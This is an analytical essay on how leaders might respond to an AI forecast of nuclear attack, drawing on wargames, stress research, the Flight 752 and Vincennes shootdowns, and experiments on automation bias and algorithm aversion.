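Sharon Weiner, a political scientist, and Moritz Kütt, a physicist, built a virtual-reality simulation that puts participants in the role of the US president. They called it the Nuclear Biscuit, after the card that carries a president's launch codes. Participants learn that about 300 Russian missiles seem to be on their way, and they have about 15 minutes to respond while aides press for a decision. Their options are three nuclear strikes of increasing size. Julian Borger reported in *The Guardian* in 2021 that, in early trials with several dozen people, a large majority ordered one of these strikes.

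This is the most discouraging result for anyone who expects leaders to wait, because it comes from the setting with the most realistic time pressure. The design may explain part of the result, since people given a menu of three strikes are likely to pick one even if they can refuse. But a real president would get a similar menu from the head of Strategic Command, so the design may be realistic in this respect. The participants were not heads of government and had not spent years thinking about the decision, and nobody would die if they were wrong. They were also responding to a reported launch, so nobody knows how many of them would have fired on a forecast.

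Experienced officials behaved quite differently in older games. Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) used declassified records of 26 political-military wargames that American policymakers played between 1958 and 1972. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents that had none. Pauly looked for the influence of deterrence, practical usefulness, the fear of setting a precedent, reputation and ethics. Such considerations take time to raise and argue over, and the players, who worked in teams, had that time. We therefore can't infer from their choices what one person would choose in seven minutes.

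The two sets of results are easy to reconcile if time and the framing of the options matter more than character. If so, leaders should act roughly like the players in Pauly's games when the forecast is of an attack next month, and more like the headset participants when it is of an attack tonight.

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer used a newer set of games to test the effect of uncertainty directly. The 580 players, who included officials and military officers, acted as cabinets in a crisis between two nuclear-armed states. The researchers varied whether a team had a cyber weapon that worked against the rival's nuclear command system, and whether its own system was vulnerable to one. Teams that feared for their own system did not rush to use nuclear weapons first, but they did consider handing launch authority to subordinates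 or machines in advance. Teams that trusted their cyber weapon were more willing to attack the rival's nuclear forces.

This suggests that a vague, worrying forecast may be less dangerous than a precise one that leaders believe. It is also some evidence against Rautenbach's argument that failing systems will make leaders impatient, at least for nuclear first use. However, the participants were players in a game rather than leaders in a real crisis, and they trusted a weapon they could attack with, whereas a forecast could only give leaders a reason to attack.

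### Stress, fear and anger

Rautenbach's prediction that frightened leaders would have little patience has some laboratory support. In *Decision Making Under Stress*, Giora Keinan (1987) gave 101 people multiple-choice problems and told some of them that they might receive electric shocks. Even with no time limit, those under threat more often answered before they had looked at all the options, and they searched the options less systematically.

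Waiting for a second source keeps options open, but stress seems to make people rule them out early. Deciding early doesn't necessarily lead to violence, because someone in a hurry may conclude that a warning is a malfunction just as easily as that it is a real launch.

Whether people take more or fewer risks depends partly on which emotion they feel. In *Fear, Anger, and Risk*, Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner (2001) found that fearful people judged risks to be higher and preferred safer choices, while angry people judged risks to be lower and took more of them. Anger tends to come with a feeling of certainty and control, so an angry president might overrate the chance that a first strike would succeed. A frightened president would probably overrate the chance of being attacked and want the safe option, but a forecast of nuclear attack leaves no safe option, because waiting risks losing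 the missiles and firing risks the country's destruction.

*Decision Making* (Janis and Mann, 1977) describes how people who see serious danger in every option often put the decision off, pass it to someone else or persuade themselves that the danger is small. If they think there is a way out but are running out of time, they may instead panic and grab the first solution that promises relief. The theory therefore predicts the delay that the SIPRI participants expected when a leader sees no good option, and the haste that Rautenbach fears when a leader believes that a good option is about to vanish. An adviser could create that belief by saying that the enemy's launchers will be out of reach in an hour.

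The false alarms show traces of both reactions. Petrov remembered sitting for some seconds unable to pick up the telephone, "like I was sitting on a hot frying pan". On 3 October 1979 a radar reported a missile heading for the sea off Oregon, and the Pentagon rang William Odom at four in the morning. He called the experience "chilling" and told Brzezinski it made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Technically the duty officer should have started a more urgent call that included Brzezinski and the defence secretary. The staff "considered it", Odom wrote the same day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). A little hesitation over the rules did no harm in that case because the object was a decaying rocket body.

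It is unclear how much of this applies to heads of state. Laboratory experiments may understate the effect, because they cannot ethically make volunteers believe that millions of people are about to die. But people who reach high office may be unusually calm, or may become so. *Leadership Is Associated with Lower Levels of Stress* (Sherman et al., 2012) found that leaders, including military officers, had lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol and reported less anxiety than non-leaders. The study measured stress in ordinary life, though, and leaders might not stay that calm during a missile attack.

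Training probably helps more than temperament. The officers who rejected the false alarms had handled ambiguous warnings for years, and presidents get almost no such practice. Jimmy Carter did take part in a mock missile attack, and found more than twenty people on the phone line. He "had no idea who most of them were", his deputy national security adviser told the National Security Archive.

Odom, by contrast, concluded from the alarms that the government should stop relying on anyone's composure. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* (June 1980), he urged Brzezinski to back programmes that would let the government survive a very large attack and respond when it chose to, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". A president with that protection could wait more safely, even if a forecast was just as frightening.

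## When the means of confirmation fail or are not independent

A president willing to wait for confirmation still needs satellites, radars, communications links and human sources that can supply it. During the American nuclear alerts of 1979 and 1980, officers determined that the alarms were false by checking sensors that were working normally. In a war they might not be able to do this, because each side would have ordinary military reasons to interfere with the other's satellites and communications.

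### Why a lost sensor is hard to interpret

Fighting may damage a satellite or a radar, or jamming may block the link that carries its data to headquarters. Technicians may find signs of an intruder in a network, and then nobody knows which data to believe. An agent in the adversary's capital may stop reporting because of an arrest, or only because the government has restricted travel and phone calls during the crisis.

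Any of these losses could be the start of a nuclear attack, since a state about to launch would want its enemy blind, but it could also be a fault or part of a conventional war. Avin and Amadae (2019) point out in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons* that many satellites and intelligence systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A state may disable one without knowing about its nuclear role, while the victim concludes that someone is attacking its nuclear forces. Espionage creates the same problem. Lindsay (2019) describes in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* an intruder who only wants to find out whether the other side's deterrent works. The defender can't distinguish this from preparation for sabotage, because both begin with the same kind of access.

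Losing a warning satellite is stronger evidence of an attack when satellites rarely fail for other reasons, as some invented figures show. Suppose a satellite stops transmitting after the earlier forecast, which left an 8 per cent chance of attack that day. If half of all nuclear attacks would begin with such a loss, and satellites fail on 5 per cent of crisis days without an attack, the loss multiplies the odds of attack by ten and raises the chance to 47 per cent. If the two sides are already fighting, and satellites fail on a quarter of days without a nuclear attack, the same loss raises the chance to only 15 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures, so two sensible advisers could disagree this widely about what the loss means.

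Losing a single sensor matters less than it used to. Schneider (2026) writes in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that missile warning once depended on a few satellites, but modern networks have many overlapping sensors, and software can partly make up for missing ones. However, the data now flows through a small number of processing centres. Schneider worries less about those centres going offline than about corrupted data, because even small manipulations could lead operators to distrust all incoming data. An AI forecast would probably come from such a centre, so a suspected intrusion could cast doubt on both the forecast and the data needed to check it.

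### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence operator lost contact with the people who could have corrected a mistake, then shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. The two main official accounts both have gaps. The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation Factual Report* (2020) draws on Iranian records and witnesses, but Iran's investigators later said the military's conduct was outside their inquiry. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) draws on classified intelligence, but its team had no access to the witnesses or the crash site. Canada had also lost 55 citizens and was seeking reparations.

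On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. At about 2 a.m. on 8 January, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Iranian commanders expected the United States to hit back, so they put air defences on their highest alert and placed mobile missile launchers near Tehran's international airport, which stayed open. The United States did not attack, but Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, later said that the air-defence network had detected incoming cruise missiles several times and warned every unit.

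One crew had failed to align its launcher with north, and was out by 105 or 107 degrees, depending on which Iranian report is right. When flight 752 took off at 6.12 a.m., it was approaching the launcher from the southeast, but on the operator's display it seemed to be coming from the southwest. The Iranian investigators reconstructed what followed, with a margin of three seconds:

| Seconds after detection | What happened |
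|---|---|
| 0 | The operator detected the aircraft |
| 25 | The operator tried to report it to the coordination centre, but the message did not get through |
| 45 | Having received no reply, the operator fired |
| 75 | The operator fired a second missile |

Under the rules, an operator who could not reach the centre had no authority to fire. Iran told the International Court of Justice in 2025 that its forces had acted "without obtaining authorisation", according to CTV News' *Iran takes Canada, UK, Sweden, Ukraine to court over 2020 downed jet*. The centre could probably have prevented the disaster, because it had cleared the flight about 20 minutes earlier and, according to the defence publisher Janes, might have spotted the alignment error if the message had arrived.

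Canada's team found no evidence of jamming and thought an overloaded system was a plausible cause, though it could not confirm that the operator had sent the message. It also blamed the commanders, because four other airliners had left on similar paths after the time Iran gave for the launcher's last move, and each should have shown up in the wrong place.

Commanders in Tehran expected an attack without any AI forecast. Their own forecast was reasonable but wrong, and it made a climbing airliner look like a cruise missile. The network's earlier warnings probably made the mistake easier, but they came from people and equipment already on alert because of the same forecast. The case also suggests that a rule requiring leaders to wait for confirmation may not be reliable. The operator was under such a rule, but seems to have treated the lack of a reply as a reason to decide alone.

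Flight 752 is weak evidence about how a head of government would respond to a forecast. The Iranian operator believed a missile was already on its way and had seconds to stop it, whereas a forecast usually leaves hours. The operator could also fire alone, but an American nuclear launch needs an authenticated order and several crews, so a failed communications link is more likely to prevent a launch than to cause one. The case is much better evidence about warning crews, and about any nuclear state that lets field commanders fire on their own.

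### Wargames with a vulnerable command system

Leaders who feared losing contact with field commanders might give them that power, as some of the 115 teams did in Schneider and colleagues' cyber wargames. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and declared that it now ruled the region. In the second, the neighbour invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces, and the players learned it was considering using them pre-emptively.

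The researchers assigned the teams at random to the four groups in the table. The cyber weapon would probably stop the other side from launching. Teams that had it and teams that faced it read almost the same description of it, including the warning that nobody knew how long the effect would last.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
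|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. Several players whose teams were only vulnerable said they had held back because they doubted their own weapons would work. But one vulnerable team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons for a successful attack on the command system, even if no nuclear attack had occurred. Under that instruction, an accidental failure in the command system that looked like sabotage could start a nuclear war.

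Players trusted the cyber weapon more than the briefing justified. In the second scenario, over 30 per cent of the teams without the weapon included it in their plans anyway. Leaders might likewise trust their own forecasting system too much and underestimate the chance that an adversary had corrupted it.

The second scenario also gives the SIPRI participants some support. Every team had been warned that the neighbour might strike first, which is a crude form of strategic warning, and 91 per cent still did not use nuclear weapons. However, the warning had no probability or deadline. The teams also decided as groups, and one player reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for pressing for nuclear use, whereas an American president's advisers cannot overrule a launch order.

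These results are limited evidence about lost confirmation, because the teams feared for their ability to launch, not for their warning sensors. Doubt that its missiles will fly gives a cabinet good reason not to start a nuclear war, whereas losing its radars leaves it unable to rule out that one has started. The numbers are also small, since 21 per cent of one group is only about six teams, and no opponent responded to the teams' plans. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more experimental games on how AI influences people making such decisions. A game in which the sensors fail after an AI forecast would test the question much more directly.

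### Two sources with the same error

Even when every sensor and link works, a second source may make the same mistakes as the forecast. The 8 per cent figure came from 1,089 warnings, of which 90 were true and 999 were false. A second source that reported an attack in 99 per cent of the true cases but only 0.1 per cent of the false ones would confirm about 89 of the true warnings and one of the false ones. When both sources report an attack, the chance that it is real would be about 99 per cent.

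Suppose instead that the second source shares data or assumptions with the forecast, and so repeats 30 per cent of its errors. It still backs 89 true warnings, but it also backs about 300 false ones. When both warn of an attack, the chance of one is only about 23 per cent.

| Share of the forecast's errors that the second source repeats | Chance of attack when both agree |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
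| 1% | 89% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 30% | 23% |
| All | 8% |

Every row also includes the second source's own 0.1 per cent of errors. A president would have the same information in each case, an alarming forecast and a second source that agreed with it. Even a little overlap makes that agreement much less reliable, because false warnings outnumber true ones by eleven to one before the check.

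Some overlaps are easy to find, such as an agent's report that the model has already used, but others are harder. Two agencies may unknowingly rely on the same agent, two models may have been trained on the same simulated crises, and an analyst who has read the forecast may look for evidence to support it. Separate instruments, which the American two-sensor rule relies on, do not fully solve the problem. A large military exercise can mislead the model, the imagery analyst and the agent at once, because each correctly detects the same preparations.

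Assuming a 99 per cent source is also generous. Satellites and radars might come close to that accuracy, but only after a launch. A more realistic human source might report half of real attacks in advance and raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other cases. Even if that source were fully independent, its agreement would raise the chance of attack from 8 to only 47 per cent, so the president would still face roughly even odds after waiting for confirmation.

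How far a crew should be reassured when a source reports nothing also depends on whether that source is working and independent. If the 99 per cent source were working and reported nothing, the chance of attack would fall from 8 per cent to below 0.1 per cent. If it had failed without anyone noticing, the chance would still be 8 per cent. The crew therefore needs to know whether a quiet source is working.

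### How a forecast changes the next alarm

A forecast also affects how people should interpret later evidence. Suppose an ambiguous satellite signal is 20 times more likely during an attack than otherwise. On a crisis day with a 1 in 1,000 chance of attack, the signal raises the chance to about 2 per cent, and most officers would want to see more evidence. If the forecast has already raised the chance to 8 per cent, the same signal raises it to about 64 per cent.

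This reasoning is correct if the forecast is sound and the signal is independent of it. Petrov doubted his screen partly because five missiles did not fit his idea of how a war would start, and good evidence can reasonably change such expectations. But a bad forecast changes them just as much. The model described earlier put the chance of attack at 80 per cent, when the true figure was about 0.4 per cent, only because half of its simulated crises ended in an attack. After adding the ambiguous signal, a president who believed the model would calculate a 99 per cent chance of attack instead of the correct figure of about 7 per cent.

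The forecast may also change the signal. Suppose a warning crew normally reports a faint trace in 60 per cent of attacks and on 3 per cent of other days, which gives the factor of 20. Told to expect an attack, the crew reports traces more readily, in 80 per cent of attacks and on 20 per cent of other days. A report is now only four times as likely during an attack as on another day, and should raise the chance of attack from 8 to about 26 per cent. A president who doesn't know this would still arrive at 64 per cent, in effect counting the forecast twice.

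### Keeping the sources apart

One remedy is to give each warning system its own algorithms and training data, as Boulanin and colleagues expected careful states to do. This would help with programming errors and corrupted data, but less with shared beliefs about the enemy, because the people writing each model's simulations would probably have read the same intelligence. Separate contractors might also build on the same commercial AI model.

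Independence would also be hard to prove. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a second system repeated no more than 1 per cent of the forecast's errors, testers would need about 300 false warnings, none of which the second system repeated. At one false warning every 100 days, that would take about 80 years, though tests on old data could shorten it.

A government could instead keep one good source, such as its best agents, out of the model and use it only to check the forecast. The forecast would be somewhat worse, and intelligence chiefs would have to resist feeding in everything they had. At the least, whoever briefs the president could list the sources the model had used. Withholding the forecast from warning crews would stop them from counting it twice, but American procedure deliberately has analysts consider the international situation, and in a serious crisis the crews would read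 the news anyway.

To guard against the loss of sensors, Lindsay recommends backup sensors and links, with a mixture of designs so that one flaw does not disable everything. Backups of the same design protect against breakdowns but not against shared errors. Mixed designs protect against both, but they are harder to fit together, and the extra data gives staff more to process. Schneider considers spreading data processing and command across several overlapping centres the safest option, but also the most expensive. Defending a few large centres costs less, but nobody could be sure that the defences would work.

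Giving nuclear warning its own satellites would make an accidental attack on them less likely, but an enemy who wanted to blind the nuclear forces would know exactly which satellites to hit. This trade-off follows from Schneider's analysis of separate networks.

A government could also order in advance that nobody may treat a failed sensor or an unanswered call as confirmation. This would be very easy and is probably worth doing. But Iran had a similar rule for its missile operators, and the operator who shot down flight 752 broke it after 20 seconds without a reply. A head of government with sole authority to launch could break the rule even more easily, because no superior could enforce it.

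## Whether trust in machines would replace checking

Rautenbach thinks people may come to trust machines so fully that a second source seems unnecessary. A leader who felt that way might not check a forecast against satellites or agents' reports. Researchers have studied trust in automation for decades, often in aviation and medicine, and have found that people sometimes trust machines too much and sometimes too little.

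Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output without adequate checking, can make people miss problems as well as act wrongly. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment in which participants using prescribing software missed errors it did not flag and acted on some incorrect alerts.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is better than a human's. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments in which people preferred human forecasters to an algorithm even after watching the algorithm do better. After a mistake, people also lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the humans.

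People sometimes rely on a machine because it is usually right. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a study of 40 clinicians who examined knee scans for torn ligaments, in which AI raised accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent. Even so, the researchers blamed automation bias for almost half of the remaining mistakes. Someone who accepts advice blindly behaves the same way as someone with good reason to accept it until the advice is wrong, so heavy reliance alone is not evidence of bias.

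Automation bias could lead a president to order a strike because a model wrongly put the chance of a nuclear attack at 80 per cent. It could also lead an analyst to overlook real preparations for an attack because the model's estimate was low. Algorithm aversion could make either of them dismiss a correct warning, but it would also protect against a first strike based on a false one.

### How a good record discourages checking

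*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 research review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. Checking takes effort, and people who check a reliable machine hardly ever find anything wrong, so they have less reason to keep checking.

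A more accurate program can let more errors through if its users check it less often. Suppose an accurate program makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 answers, and its users check one answer in ten. They will catch about one mistake and miss nine. Suppose also that an erratic program makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 answers, but its users have learned to check nine answers in ten. They will catch about 45 mistakes and miss five.

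*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment that used a similar sequence of good and bad advice. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

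Experience reduced these very large effects but did not eliminate them. However, every reader saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from that good start. The error rate of 12 in 40 also does not indicate how often a real product would mislead its users.

Leaders' trust in a nuclear forecasting system could depend on how often it gave false warnings. If it gave one on 1 per cent of days, that would be three or four a year, and its users would probably soon stop taking it seriously. If it had given no warning in ten years of peace, it would have been right every day, and users might believe its first warning at once. Horowitz and colleagues worry that accuracy in peacetime could lull leaders into this kind of trust. But the record would be almost no evidence that the warning was right, because a program that forecast peace every day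 would have the same record.

People also tend to defer more when an answer is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. A radiologist can look at the mammogram again, but leaders can't check the forecast of an attack this way because the attack hasn't happened yet.

### Nine thousand people identifying aircraft

Most experiments on automation bias have been small and used civilian tasks. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment on a military task, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including five nuclear-armed states.

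Participants had to identify an aircraft as their own country's military or an enemy's by the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and ten or seven seconds to answer. In most rounds, a supposed team member then offered an identification. The researchers described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either having had "extensive testing and training" or still being tested. They decided at random whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

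On the main measure, people switched their answers 23 per cent of the time. Advice that is right half the time at random will contradict only about half of all first answers, so if people changed only the answers that the advice contradicted, they switched in nearly half of the disagreements.

Reliance on the AI rose and then fell as people's background in AI increased. The index of background combined what people knew about AI, how familiar they were with it and whether they had used it. The estimated switching rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent at the peak and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that novices are wary, people who know a little overestimate what AI can do, and people who know a lot are more selective.

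This pattern is relevant to Rautenbach's prediction because it suggests that trust need not keep growing as people get used to AI. But the differences are modest, and few participants had much background in AI. Only 25 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Switching also measures reliance on good and bad advice alike, so a lower rate is not necessarily better.

People's confidence in their own ability also mattered. After AI advice, people who had got every practice round right switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who had got none right. But when the advice came from a human analyst with extensive training, both groups switched about 24 per cent of the time.

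### Cadets compared with civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

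| | Civilians | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch to the AI's correct answer, as a share of the same rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Net agreement that AI is more accurate than people | +27 points | −7 points |

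Cadets were less than half as likely as civilians to make a mistake by following the AI. The estimates in the third row adjust for practice scores, age, sex and views on AI, and their margins of error do not overlap. The cadets also paid more attention to evidence of the adviser's quality. They switched almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, but whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference to them.

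The fourth row probably overstates algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues treat it as a sign that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. But the 1,592 rounds counted for the civilians are about what one would expect if every easier round with AI advice were included. In that case, the figure includes people whose first answer already matched the AI's and so had nothing to change.

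The experiment is encouraging about young officers but provides little evidence about presidents. The cadets were about 22 years old and earning bonus marks for a course, and their mistakes harmed no one. Kahn and colleagues can't prove that military training explains the difference between the cadets and the civilians, and the civilians had taken the test three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. They also did not test whether people fail to act when a machine gives no warning.

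The choice of rounds matters even more here. Cadets resisted bad advice when they could check it by looking at the aircraft. Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of this comparison because some of the evidence was hidden. A forecast of nuclear attack is closer to those rounds. In the nine-country experiment, people switched their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds.

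### Patriot crews and the USS *Vincennes*

Early in the Iraq war, in 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In both cases a person made the final decision to fire, but believed the automated radar system's wrong identification of the aircraft. Horowitz and colleagues report that army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question" among Patriot crews.

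War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) puts more weight on the Patriot crews' limited understanding of a very complex machine. Limited understanding is compatible with automation bias, because people who don't understand how a system fails have little idea when to doubt it. The crews now practise situations like those of 2003.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and trusted its own mistaken judgement. The ship's computers recorded the airliner climbing, while sailors in the control room reported it descending towards them.

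The Patriot crews trusted their machine when they would have done better to doubt it, partly because they had become used to letting it run on its automatic settings. The *Vincennes* crew had the opposite problem, partly because they were piecing together a picture of the battle from many reports, and the computer's data were only one of them.

But both crews wrongly believed there was a threat and fired. The 2003 crew accepted the machine's report of a threat, while the 1988 crew set aside machine data that contradicted one. Two accidents cannot establish a rule, particularly as inquiries rarely examine crews who avoid a mistake. Still, they suggest that people's expectations may affect whether they believe a machine as much as their general trust in machines does.

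A president who expects an attack might then accept a forecast of 80 per cent without question and dismiss one of 2 per cent as naive. This would produce the outcome Rautenbach fears even if no one had come to trust machines implicitly, so a president who is sceptical of machines would not necessarily be cautious.

### AI-supported targeting in Gaza and Iran

Recent wars provide the largest examples of officers acting on AI output under pressure. In Gaza, the Israeli military used decision-support systems called Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets and search databases of suspected combatants. Early reports said officers had only seconds to decide on each of Lavender's targets. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong, citing a later *Washington Post* investigation. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders required under their rules of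 engagement.

They do not give a figure for how long officers took, so the length of the checks remains in dispute, as does who was responsible. If officers approved targets in seconds because they trusted the software, that was automation bias. But if commanders had decided in advance to accept a certain risk of error, officers could have followed the rules carefully and still approved many wrong targets. A government could likewise decide before a crisis that 80 per cent was enough to act on a nuclear forecast.

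In the 2026 war against Iran, American forces used the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. Kahn and colleagues cite Bloomberg reporting that Maven brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and that AI helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. Scharre and Depp write that the Pentagon used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. Before the war, an army unit of 20 people using Maven had matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

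These accounts document how quickly information reached commanders, but not how long anyone spent checking it. A commander who receives a file within minutes could in principle spend the time saved reading it, but the number of strikes makes it hard to believe this happened for every target. A force that approved 2,000 targets in a week would average one every five minutes, day and night, although many officers could share the work.

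A nuclear decision would differ from approving conventional strikes. Officers who approve conventional strikes make similar decisions repeatedly, and they may check less as the routine becomes familiar. A mistaken conventional strike can kill many civilians, but it does not normally put the attacker's own country at risk of destruction. Commanders can also delegate conventional strikes to specialists. A president would be facing an AI forecast of nuclear attack for the first time and would have every reason to question it.

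The comparison applies better to the intelligence analysts who would prepare the forecast. They may use the same software on the same day for conventional targets and for the adversary's nuclear forces. If they are used to approving its output quickly for the conventional targets, they may not slow down for the nuclear ones.

### Advice from language models

Language models can make a case fluently and answer objections, so people might trust them more readily than they would trust a label on a radar screen. The best experiments on this come from medicine, where mistakes can be serious and researchers know the right answer.

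*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial, tested doctors trained in AI on six cases, for which they could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three cases. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, those doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9 per cent for the doctors with error-free suggestions.

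So neither training nor the freedom to ignore the model fully protected them from its errors. They seem to have trusted the model too much, but not blindly. Half of their cases contained a planted error, and their scores would probably have fallen much further if they had followed every one.

Other doctors have made too little use of a good model. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some of their 50 physicians access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that these physicians scored 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it. The physicians had up to an hour for six cases, so they had time to consult it.

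A trial with real patients also found little sign that doctors blindly copied a chatbot. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes which doctors had received the chatbot's assessment, and did little better than chance. This is reassuring about ordinary consultations, though the notes might also have looked alike because the chatbot and the doctors usually agreed.

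Conditions in a nuclear crisis would be less favourable to checking. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites evidence that automation bias is especially strong in ambiguous or rare cases, under time pressure, and when the screen encourages people to accept an answer by default. A forecast of an imminent attack would be ambiguous, rare and urgent. However, the prescribing experiment found that neither interruptions nor harder tasks increased automation bias, so the evidence on workload is mixed.

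The same article describes a study in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with a conversational AI. Their confidence rose even when the AI had led them from a right answer to a wrong one, and in about a third of cases it rose when the results did not justify it. A president might therefore feel surer after questioning an AI adviser without having learned anything about whether the forecast was right.

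People may also draw the wrong lesson when advice fails. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) reports an experiment in which 26 people commanded a small naval battle in a game, with one AI adviser for attack and another for defence. Neither adviser was a language model. Players had 30 seconds for each decision and saw the result only at the end of a game. After doing badly, they often blamed the wrong adviser and changed decisions that had little to do with the failure. The sample is small, but a government with several AI tools would have a similar problem after a false alarm, and might lose confidence in the one that had been right.

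### Training, explanations and wording

A widely cited review, whose abstract Ethical Psychology (2026) reprints, lists training and an emphasis on the user's accountability among the things that reduce automation bias. Later experiments are less encouraging. The doctors in the 2025 trial had trained in AI and still followed some of its errors. Presidents already know they are responsible for the final decision, and BrainFacts reports that reminding people of their responsibility did not help in an experiment on hiring software.

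Warning people that the software makes mistakes may do slightly more to encourage checking. In the hiring experiment *Check the box!*, participants who were warned spent an average of 74 seconds on one set of detailed pages, compared with 48 seconds in the control group. This is weak evidence because times varied so much between participants, and more time on a page does not guarantee better decisions.

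A leader could ask the model why it expects an attack, but its explanation might not prevent misplaced trust. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. A convincing explanation for a false forecast may be worse than none, especially if the adversary's actual preparations fit the explanation.

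It may help more to change what the machine reports. Horowitz and colleagues point out that the Soviet satellites in 1983 had detected flashes of light, while Petrov's screen displayed "launch", which is a conclusion about what caused the flashes. An officer who reads "flash" has to consider what besides a launch could have caused it, such as sunlight on clouds. This extra step takes time, which is a real drawback when missiles may be half an hour away.

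Jon Wolfsthal compared two displays, one reporting fuelling and the other showing an inference that a launch is being prepared. War on the Rocks suggests that an analyst who reads the first might look for more information.

This remedy is harder to apply to a forecast, because an 80 per cent chance of attack is already an interpretation of what sensors have detected. Designers could still put the observations first: twelve launchers have left their base, radio traffic has doubled, and two of the four usual signs of an exercise are missing. The probability and its assumed base rate could follow. The hiring research offers some support for this, since several separate ratings helped people more than a single combined score. Leaders have hours to read a forecast, so they could take the extra step more easily than Petrov could have.

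A busy staff would probably undo some of this work, because someone has to reduce the forecast to one line in the morning briefing, and that line is likely to give only the number.

### Operators, advisers and leaders

Operators who use one automated system every day, as the Patriot crews did, could realistically come to trust it almost implicitly. American missile-warning crews have some protection against this because they routinely compare sensors and have long experience of false alarms. The cadets' results also suggest that good training could help where people can check the evidence for themselves. The greater danger for missile-warning crews may be software that discards false missile tracks. After it has correctly discarded thousands, nobody may check whether it has discarded a real one.

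Advisers and intelligence analysts are most likely to trust a forecast too much. They will have used AI for many ordinary questions that it answers increasingly well, and may come to trust its forecasts of nuclear attack as much, though the accuracy of those forecasts is unknown. They will also have the least time to check a forecast during a crisis. Rival agencies might catch each other's mistakes, unless they all use similar models. A whole government is still unlikely to trust a forecast completely, since even the most reliant groups in these experiments rejected a lot of advice.

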